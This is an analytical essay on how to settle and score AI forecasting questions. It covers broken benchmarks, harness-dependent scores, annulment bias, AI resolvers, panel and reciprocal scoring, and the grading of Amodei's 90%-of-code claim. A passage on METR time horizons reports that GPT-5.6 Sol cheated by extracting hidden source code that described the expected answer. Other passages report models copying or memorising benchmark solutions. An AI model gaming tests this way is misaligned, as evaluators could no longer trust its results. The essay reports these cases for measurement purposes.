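In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems described in the first section. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, the tests for one problem required a function called `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

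That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model without prior knowledge of the problems would have had trouble scoring much above 84%. But models often have that knowledge, because the problems come from public code that developers use for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Nobody can tell from a model's total score how much faulty tests lowered it and how much memorised answers raised it.

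The audit came out almost eight weeks after the survey's deadline. The organisers had already settled the survey's SWE-bench question at 80.9%, and there is little reason to reopen it, since forecasters were asked for the best score, which this was. Questions that were still open are harder to settle, because if other developers follow OpenAI and stop reporting scores, the best published score may stay flat even while models improve.

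OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models could score that high despite the broken tasks partly because some tests accept incomplete fixes. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because of this copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A contest that followed OpenAI's advice in February and switched to SWE-bench Pro would still have been using a faulty benchmark to settle its questions.

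FrontierMath also had errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a second version a month later. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. An administrator who had to settle a question on 31 May would have had only the old scores, which Epoch no longer trusted.

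Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models scored higher on the corrected version but ranked in a similar order. The correction therefore matters more for a question about whether any model will reach 80% than for one about which company will lead.

Smaller revisions can also decide a close question. On 23 January 2026, Epoch changed several models' scores because of faults in two problems from Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Tier 4 had only 48 private problems, so each counted for about two percentage points. In November 2025, Epoch had raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens, the units of text they read and write. It reran some strong models under the new limit, so some of that month's improvement may have come from the change.

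### One model, two official scores

Even a sound benchmark can give very different results depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model receives and retains. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results for the model. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to also preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

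| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

A question about whether any model would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would settle as No under the Standard harness and Yes under the Provider Adapter harness. Naming ARC Prize as the source wouldn't determine which result counts, because it ran both tests and now reports both results. A spending cap of $20,000, though meant to make the test harder, would admit only the higher scores, because it would exclude every Standard run and allow four of the six Provider Adapter runs.

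The Standard score is better for comparing companies, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer using OpenAI's own features could get. If a question didn't specify either and forecasters had seen only Standard scores when they entered, the Standard harness seems the safer choice. But they had some warning that the choice of harness could matter, because in July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how retaining reasoning and condensing histories helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

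News reports are a risky source for settling such questions. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

Rules about repeated attempts can have a similar effect. For its survey, AI Digest rejected o3's reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because, according to Binksmith and colleagues, it was the best of five attempts, and real programmers can't check their work against the hidden tests. But it accepted a RE-Bench score for which Claude had made 128 attempts at each task, because the attempts together still cost less than paying people.

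The winner of a Polymarket contract on the best AI model can depend on which version of a leaderboard the contract uses. These contracts use Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers from different models. Its rankings are available with or without "style control", an adjustment for features such as length and formatting. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* lists a contract that uses the adjustment, while Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* gives the terms of one that doesn't.

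### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR defines a model's "time horizon" as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR (2026) warned that its June results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

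METR's standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure. METR also calculated the result with those attempts counted as successes, and with them excluded. Excluding them removed all the data from several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the estimate became very uncertain.

Suppose Ana had forecast this time horizon with a median of 20 hours. She expects errors in proportion, so that 10 hours and 40 hours are equally likely, and her distribution is a bell curve in the logarithm of the hours, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Her log density score for an outcome of x hours is

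−ln(0.8 × √(2π)) − (ln x − ln 20)² / (2 × 0.8²).

The first term, −0.70, is the score at the peak of her curve, and the second is how far her score falls below that. For 11.3 hours, ln x − ln 20 is −0.57, so her score falls by 0.57² / 1.28, or about 0.3 nats. Chloe has a higher median, 60 hours, and a wider curve, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

| Cheating attempts | METR's estimate | 95% interval | Ana's fall from her peak | Ana's score | Chloe's score |
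|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 | 0.3 | −0.95 | −2.07 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 | 1.3 | −1.95 | −1.11 |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | at least 5.3 | −5.99 or lower | −1.89 or lower |

The forecasts and the model's behaviour are the same in every row, but Ana wins if the cheating attempts count as failures, and Chloe wins under the other two treatments. In the last row, which uses exactly 270 hours, Chloe leads by 4.1 nats, enough to decide a small contest.

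If the question asked for METR's estimate under its standard method, an administrator should choose 11.3 hours. But METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust, so a question that required a reliable measurement would have no answer. The standard estimate is also uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Ana would score 1.5 nats below her maximum if the answer were 5 hours, and 0.4 nats below it if the answer were 40.

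With an open upper bound at 50 hours, the second and third results would count as the same outcome, which limits the damage from very high estimates. An administrator would still have to choose between that outcome and 11.3 hours.

### Fallback sources and panels

Naming a fallback source takes only a few extra lines in the criteria. Under Polymarket's June contract, if Chatbot Arena is down at the deadline, settlement is postponed until the site is back online. If it never returns, the market settles by "another resolution source", which the contract doesn't name, so someone still has to make the difficult choice of which source to use. Waiting suits a temporary outage, but it delays payment and can't recover a measurement nobody made, like the two missing RE-Bench tasks. A fallback also has to measure the same thing as the original source. OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 would be a poor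 substitute for Epoch's because they differed by more than five points.

A panel of judges can deal with problems the question writer didn't foresee, but it costs more and may be inconsistent. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which produced 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, which produced 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. A question about whether more than 30% of the tasks were broken would have resolved No under the first method and Yes under the second. Organisers should therefore choose the judges and their procedure in advance.

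Judges should also have no stake in the answer. Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to a vote by holders of a digital token called UMA. First, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, commonly about $750, and others have two hours to challenge it. If the dispute continues, token holders vote over about two days, and those with more tokens get more votes, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote*. In the case it covers, a $16 million market on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files in 2025 settled as Yes even though the administration had released no documents.

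This is faster than recruiting experts, but a few wealthy holders can control the result. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, cited by The Defiant, found that the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put total trading in disputed Polymarket events at $972 million, which overstates how much money depended on the votes because it includes all trading on those events. A disputed contract on the best AI model would go through the same process.

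### Partial payment

An administrator who can't choose between Yes and No can pay both sides something. Kalshi did this in February 2026 in a case unrelated to AI. Traders had bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl halftime show. She appeared and danced, but it was unclear whether she sang. *It's Not On The House* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, reports that Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument. Kalshi stopped trading and paid the last market price, 74 cents for each No contract and 26 cents for each Yes contract. Polymarket settled a similar contract as Yes, a decision that traders had disputed, according to Fortune (2026).

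Kalshi's payments for Yes and No added up to a dollar, so it kept none of the money at stake. But traders who were sure they had won received only part of what they expected. One who had backed Yes complained to the federal regulator and asked for about $3,700. Paying the last price also gives traders a reason to push the price in their favour if they expect trading to halt. In an unclear case, the price partly reflects guesses about how the platform will rule, so it isn't independent evidence of what happened.

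A contest that uses scoring rules can do something similar by averaging each entrant's scores under the possible outcomes. If the organisers give Yes a weight of 26%, a forecaster gets 26% of her Yes score plus 74% of her No score. She still does best by honestly reporting the weight she expects Yes to get, but somebody has to choose the weights. Giving METR's three results equal weight would give Ana an average of −2.96 and Chloe −1.69. Chloe would win mainly because one of the three results counts cheating as success, which is not METR's standard method.

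### What annulment leaves out

Annulling a question is easy, but it can bias a ranking if some outcomes make annulment more likely than others, even though nobody gains or loses points on the question. This is probably common in AI, because a sudden improvement can take a model beyond what a test can measure, or reveal faults in the test that didn't matter when scores were low.

Suppose Ben and Chloe forecast whether there will be a large jump on each of ten benchmarks. Ben gives each jump a 10% chance and Chloe gives each one 30%. Three jumps happen, but the new scores on two of those benchmarks lead to a dispute, and the organisers annul those two questions.

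| Forecaster | Mean Brier score on all ten | Mean after two annulments |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, 10% on each | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Chloe, 30% on each | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Chloe was perfectly calibrated and should have won, but Ben finishes ahead of her. After the annulments, jumps appear to have happened in only one of eight cases, so the record also makes progress look steadier than it was.

Organisers can publish every annulled question with its forecasts and the reason for annulling it, then calculate the ranking under each plausible answer to check whether the annulments affected who won. If they did, readers should know. Annulment is still the right choice when no reasonable reading of the criteria gives an answer, but organisers can too easily use it to avoid an argument.

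### Letting AI settle the questions

Checking outcomes by hand takes time. An expert who checked 100 questions written by Bosse and colleagues' system spent an average of 13 minutes on each, even with AI assistance. At that rate, checking all 1,499 questions in the set would have taken about 325 hours.

The researchers built an automated resolver instead. Three AI agents, all running on Gemini 3 Pro, searched the web and settled each question independently. If they disagreed, a fourth agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 tried again to settle the question. Compared with the expert's answers, the resolver made four mistakes in 100 questions. The researchers estimate its error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

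The automated resolver did worst on questions that should have been annulled, missing two of the three that the expert had annulled. It annulled only five of all 1,499 questions, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. The agents tended to trust short search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. An organiser who relied on them would avoid the bias from too many annulments but would get confident answers to questions that should have been annulled.

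The agents also had trouble with databases that require filling in a form, with long PDF documents, and with proving that an obscure event hadn't happened. One question asked whether a US government department would list certain grants during a particular period. Gemini looked at the current page and accepted its "last updated" date, while Opus, with some instructions, found archived copies from the right dates. Questions about who led an AI leaderboard at the end of December also need archived copies if nobody looks until January.

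An organiser could let AI agents settle the questions they all agree on and give the rest to a person. The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, which would take a person about 28 hours at 13 minutes each. Any mistake that all three agents made would still go unnoticed, so checking a random sample of the questions they agreed on would also be sensible.

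## Asking about outcomes too distant or vague to settle

Organisers can usually settle a question about next year's benchmark scores if they word it carefully. Careful wording helps much less with the questions planners care about most, such as when general AI will arrive, how much AI will change society by 2040, or whether it will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

Some of these questions ask about outcomes that are too distant. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses forecasts collected in 1988 and 1997 and analysed in 2022 and 2023. An AI contest on that schedule would name its winners in the 2050s. Few people will work harder today for a prize that far off. A prize also couldn't reward a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive it.

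Scoring the early years separately doesn't help much. Suppose Ana gives general AI a 50% chance by 2040, including 5% by the end of 2027, while Ben gives it 10% by 2040, including 1% by the end of 2027. If 2027 ends without general AI, their log scores for that date are −0.05 and −0.01. Ben leads by only 0.04 nats, even though Ana's probability for 2040 is five times his.

Other questions would remain open to argument even after their date had passed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first report on the LEAP panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Respondents used the writer Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale", which puts the video recorder at level 6, electricity at 8 and the Industrial Revolution at 9. On average, experts gave a 32% chance to level 9 or above, and the public gave 22%. The organisers told respondents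 that they would never resolve the question because it was inherently subjective, and instead offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations.

### What a panel will say

When nobody can measure an outcome, organisers can ask forecasters to predict a group's opinion of it, then settle the question with a survey. This is called an intersubjective question. LEAP used one for the general pace of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario; an effective collaborator in the moderate one; and able to match or surpass the best people in most fields in the rapid one. Respondents forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists, surveyed in December 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow.

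The first figure is a share of a panel, not a probability, though the original report presented it as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. People with very different beliefs about AI can expect the same share.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
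| Ben | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Chloe | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Ben gives rapid progress a 5% chance. He expects 80% of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 20% to say so if it doesn't, so his expected share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, or 23%. Chloe thinks rapid progress is quite likely but expects half the panel to deny it if it happens. Only Ana, who trusts the panel completely, has the belief that the original report attributed to the average expert.

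The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores single-number forecasts by squared error, which rewards reporting the average of the possible shares, so all three should answer 23%. If it used absolute error, they would do best to report their medians, which are 0% for Ana, 20% for Ben and 5% for Chloe.

Critics raised the problem soon after the report came out in November 2025. One, who worked through a similar example, also argued that many respondents had probably answered the wrong question. The organisers had asked about a share of the panel, but in a footnote to their report they described the question as being about the probability of the panel's choice, and in the main text they presented the answers as the probability of the scenario itself. The question was more than three pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading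 it. Murphy and colleagues had already excluded another question, on AI in school classrooms, because respondents interpreted it in opposing ways.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, so organisers couldn't score a direct question. They also argued that some people will call progress rapid whatever happens, and that asking them about the rest of the panel yields a more useful forecast. These are good reasons to ask about the panel, but the correction can't show which question each respondent had in mind. The critics suggested also asking for each person's own probability and scoring only the forecast about the panel. Adding that question seems worthwhile, because it would show what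 the experts themselves believe.

Critics also complained that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can plan and book a family holiday, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Respondents couldn't choose a scenario with less progress. Critics thought that calling this scenario "slow" might lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would, and pointed out that Metaculus' forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032.

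The institute's researchers replied that panellists only have to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The critics' doubts about software now look misplaced. METR's standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, 11.3 hours, is uncertain but close to what the scenario describes, although METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs. The doubts about robots have held up better. If software reaches the rapid scenario by 2030 while robots fall short of the slow one, panellists will have to decide which matters more, and forecasters have to guess how they will decide.

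The panel's membership could also change. If the original panel is unavailable, the institute will recruit another with the same mix of 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. Panellists also have a stake in the result, since someone who forecast a large share for "slow" would score better if more people chose it. With 339 experts, a single vote changes the share by only 0.3 percentage points, so this matters only if many panellists vote to improve their own scores.

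### What one named person will say

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which made him the question's only judge. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI has arrived by 2030 is much easier to settle than whether it has, because somebody only has to ask him. But entrants have to forecast his definition of AGI, his willingness to commit himself and whether he will still be available to answer. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030 and thinks Bostrom would then be 90% likely to affirm it should forecast 9%, but so should someone who gives AGI a 30% chance and thinks he would be only 30% likely to affirm it. The outcome also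 depends on one person's peculiarities, which a panel would average out. An organiser who uses a single judge should at least publish the judge's definition before forecasting starts and name a replacement.

A No answer will probably reveal little, because the superforecasters' log score would then be only 0.08 nats better than the experts'. If the answer is Yes, the experts' score will be 2.2 nats better.

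### Paying people to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong track records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. Reciprocal scoring doesn't need a judge or a later survey, so the organisers can calculate the payments as soon as forecasting closes, even for a question about 2100.

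The method relies on the truth being the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. But people can also agree on an answer that takes less work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer.

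If everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, the other two can win only by doing it too. This assumes that careful people reach the same answer, which is a strong assumption for a subject like AGI, where experts disagree by decades.

In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, and each error costs her its square multiplied by the weight. Her best report is

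(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π).

If Ana thinks the other forecasters are unbiased, she expects their estimate to match her own, so she reports what she believes. But suppose she estimates that general AI will arrive in 2032, expects the others to say 2040, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. She should then report 2038, the average of the two dates with three times as much weight on 2040.

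Karger and colleagues' answer is to recruit people so accurate that nobody has reason to expect them to be biased. But most superforecasters earned their reputations on geopolitical questions, so an entrant in an AI contest could reasonably suspect them of bias about AI.

Private information causes a similar problem, because a forecaster gains nothing by using evidence the other group doesn't have. Large teams can help. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But outsiders have practically no chance of finding an AI company's unpublished results, so an employee who knew about them would score better by ignoring them.

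Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. In June 2021 they asked people to forecast ten quantities just under four weeks ahead, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. The sample was 1,284 people after exclusions, randomly assigned to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers drew the prizewinners at random.

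On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for those scored against the panel and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the two scored groups could easily be due to chance, but both did clearly better than the control group.

People scored on outcomes also did better on a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, at −0.61 to −0.51. But that measure isn't proper. It adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, so a forecaster does best by setting every percentile to her average expectation. People scored on outcomes gave narrower typical ranges on eight of the ten questions, which probably explains at least part of their lead.

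The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try about as hard as ordinary scoring does. The experiment provides little evidence about forecasts for 2040, because respondents had a link to past data for every question and were forecasting less than a month ahead.

A second study shows how a whole group can be wrong together. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives various Covid-19 policies would save. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, which could be checked later. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

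This shows that close agreement between independent teams is weak evidence of accuracy when everyone has read the same models and news. It doesn't prove that their ranking of the policies was wrong, and later research supported parts of it, such as the small benefit of banning only very large gatherings. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

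Shared error is a danger in AI forecasting. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated several AI benchmark results in the 2022 tournament. Under reciprocal scoring, people in either group could have earned money by predicting the other group's mistaken forecasts.

The method may be more useful for finding good forecasters than for answering distant questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from Telling the Future, reports that scores for predicting other people's forecasts identify skilled forecasters almost as well as scores based on outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list these scores as one way to find skilled people when questions take years to resolve. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends them for judging explanations and policy options, but as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

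### Short-run accuracy as a stand-in

Another approach is to see who forecasts the next few years well and trust those people about the rest of the century. The 2022 tournament was partly designed to test this. It also gave specialists and superforecasters four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much.

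By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, including risks from AI. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The most accurate quarter of entrants did not lean clearly towards seeing the danger from AI as small or as large, so these results do not support the claim that good forecasters hold either view.

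Short-run accuracy could still help in judging long-run forecasts, despite the institute's finding. The institute compared short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs, because nobody yet knows whose long-run forecasts are accurate. Suppose the true risk is 5%, the most accurate forecasters all say 5%, and the others split evenly between 1% and 9%. The correlation between accuracy and estimated risk would be zero, because both groups average 5%, yet anyone who trusted the accurate forecasters would get the right answer. To detect this, an analyst would also have to check whether the accurate forecasters agree more closely with each other.

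The accuracy scores were also imprecise. They came from 38 questions, many about subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. If only a tenth of the variation in these scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and beliefs would appear as about 0.13, too small to detect reliably among 169 people. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, when the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-run risk.

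Organisers can also choose short-run questions that bear on long-run outcomes. In a separate project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together the two groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds.

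Suppose Ana gives a catastrophe a 10% chance. She thinks it 30% likely that AI systems will be running their own research by 2030, and says she would raise her estimate to 24% if they were. To be consistent, she would have to lower it to 4% if they weren't, because 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. In 2030, organisers can score her 30% and check whether she revises her long-run estimate as she said she would, but the 24% and the 4% are still opinions that nobody can score.

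### What revisions can show

Every forecast leaves a record of revisions, even if nobody can settle the question. If Ana gives an event a 40% chance today but expects to give it 60% next month, she should say 60% now. She can still expect to change her mind, as long as the possible changes average out. For example, she might think she is equally likely to say 30% or 50% next month. If p₀ is her probability today and p₁ is her probability next month, coherence requires that

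expected value of p₁ = p₀.

If other people can predict the direction of her next revision from her earlier ones, she is probably reacting too slowly to news.

The Metaculus median forecast for the first "weakly general AI" system went from April 2027 to November 2027 and then to August 2028, where it stood in late July 2026. By October 2026 it was 3 September 2027, almost a year earlier than in July. The first two changes were both towards later dates, but they were weak evidence of a trend. If each change is equally likely to go in either direction, two changes will go the same way half the time.

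A median date can also move later without anyone making a mistake. Suppose Ana thinks general AI has the same chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, and a 50% chance of arriving within the next two years. If a year passes without it, her median is still two years away, so the date is now a year later. Her forecasts are consistent, because she had also given a 29% chance that it would arrive during that first year. The Metaculus median can also change because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind.

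Over a longer period, most estimates have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, the median expert's date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. They think the evidence is stronger because prediction markets and models based on computing power moved in the same direction. But people using all these methods were reacting to many of the same new AI systems, so the shifts reflect something closer to one large surprise than several independent ones. A good forecaster should make a large revision after a real surprise. Sarma and colleagues also note that different phrasings of the same definition can move estimates by 10 to 15 years.

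A better test would use many questions that depend on different news. An analyst could check whether upward revisions tend to follow earlier upward revisions, which would suggest that forecasters update too slowly. To check for overreaction, the analyst could compare the sum of the squared changes in a probability p with the fall in p(1 − p), the uncertainty term from the Brier score. For a coherent forecaster, the two should be equal on average. A forecaster who goes from 40% to 60% and back twice has squared changes that add up to 0.16, but is no more certain than at the start. A forecaster who does this on many questions is probably overreacting to news.

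These checks can expose bad forecasting habits, but they can't show who is right about general AI. Ben, who says 15% and never changes his mind, would pass both.

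## Grading public claims that were never written as questions

The questions in the last section were hard to settle, but each had a fixed wording and asked for a number. Most public predictions about AI, such as a chief executive's remarks on stage or a researcher's essay, don't include a probability, and people often interpret the words differently. A year later, they argue about whether the prediction came true. The rules for writing a good question still help, but a grader has to apply them to words she can't change.

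### Turning a remark into a claim

A grader needs the exact words of the claim and the date it was made, from a transcript or recording if there is one. Headlines tend to drop words such as "may", and "within a year" means little without a starting date.

She then lists the ways a fair listener could have understood the claim at the time. This is easiest before anyone knows the outcome. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote a more precise version of that prediction in advance and gave it about a 6% chance. Anyone who thinks the precise version is unfair can object before the outcome is known.

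She should also choose her evidence before looking at it, and the evidence has to measure what the forecast claimed. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against his advice, but his forecast was about how well software would read scans, and hospitals might hire more radiologists even if software read scans better. The site publishes its criteria and a log of changes, and two AI models check its verdicts blind. Both agreed with this verdict, but if they applied the same criterion, their agreement doesn't show that the criterion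 was right.

The grader shouldn't be the person who made the claim or someone who publicly bet against it, though self-graders aren't always generous. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, first graded the prediction as clearly wrong, and then found the case more ambiguous. Graders should publish doubtful cases with the verdict under each reading. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also lists what would change its grades.

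### Did AI write 90% of the code?

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, where the host asked him how AI would affect jobs. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build, how it should fit with other code, and whether the design was secure.

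The deadline for the 90% was therefore September 2025. The twelve-month claim contains a "may" and no probability, so almost no outcome could contradict it. Fortune (2025) reported the same week that AI would be writing 90% of "all the code produced". Its photo caption attributed to him the claim that AI would write all code within a year, which is bolder than the claim he made.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or what counts as AI writing it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) examined the possible readings a little over seven months after the speech, relying partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It distinguished merged code, which engineers add to a shared code base, from all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away. For the wider industry, AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All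 Code in 12 Months* gives Microsoft's own figure of roughly 30% in mid-2025. Microsoft is only one company, but it sells AI coding tools, so the average company was probably not far ahead of it.

| Whose code | What counts | Share written by AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All professional programmers | The company's own count | About 30% at Microsoft | False |
| Anthropic as a whole | Merged lines | About 50% | False |
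| Anthropic as a whole | All useful code | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Unclear |
| A minority of Anthropic's teams | Merged lines | About 90% | True |

Amodei's defence uses the last two rows. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and that people thought his forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. Later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

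He was also right that a very large change was coming. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. A forecast of little change would have been much further off than his.

The case against Amodei is that few listeners would take an unqualified "the code" to mean the code of some teams at one company. Even for Anthropic as a whole, 50% is well below 90%. Redwood Research also objects that he never clearly corrected the phrase "absolutely true", which journalists then repeated.

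The graders mostly agree that he missed. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, rates the claim "False in the relevant sense", and AI Forecast Ledger also marks it as missed. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a commentator's verdict after one year, is more lenient and calls him wrong only because the remark was "too facile". A miss seems the fairest single grade, with a note that the outcome is doubtful if throwaway scripts count. Redwood Research wasn't a neutral judge, since its grader had expected the claim to fail and published the detailed definition after the deadline.

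Taylor objects partly because he thinks lines of code are the wrong measure. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day by hand. With AI she merges 1,000, of which 900 are for web pages that display results and that she wouldn't otherwise have built. AI now writes 90% of her code, but her main work goes no faster. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really did write 90% of code, engineers' productivity would less than double.

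The definition can also change between announcements. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Four months later the official figure was "more than 80%". Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders' higher estimates include scripts and experimental code, while the official figure covers only merged lines and misses some of Claude's work. Someone who compared the two figures without reading the footnote would conclude that AI's share had fallen.

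### Why hit rates mislead

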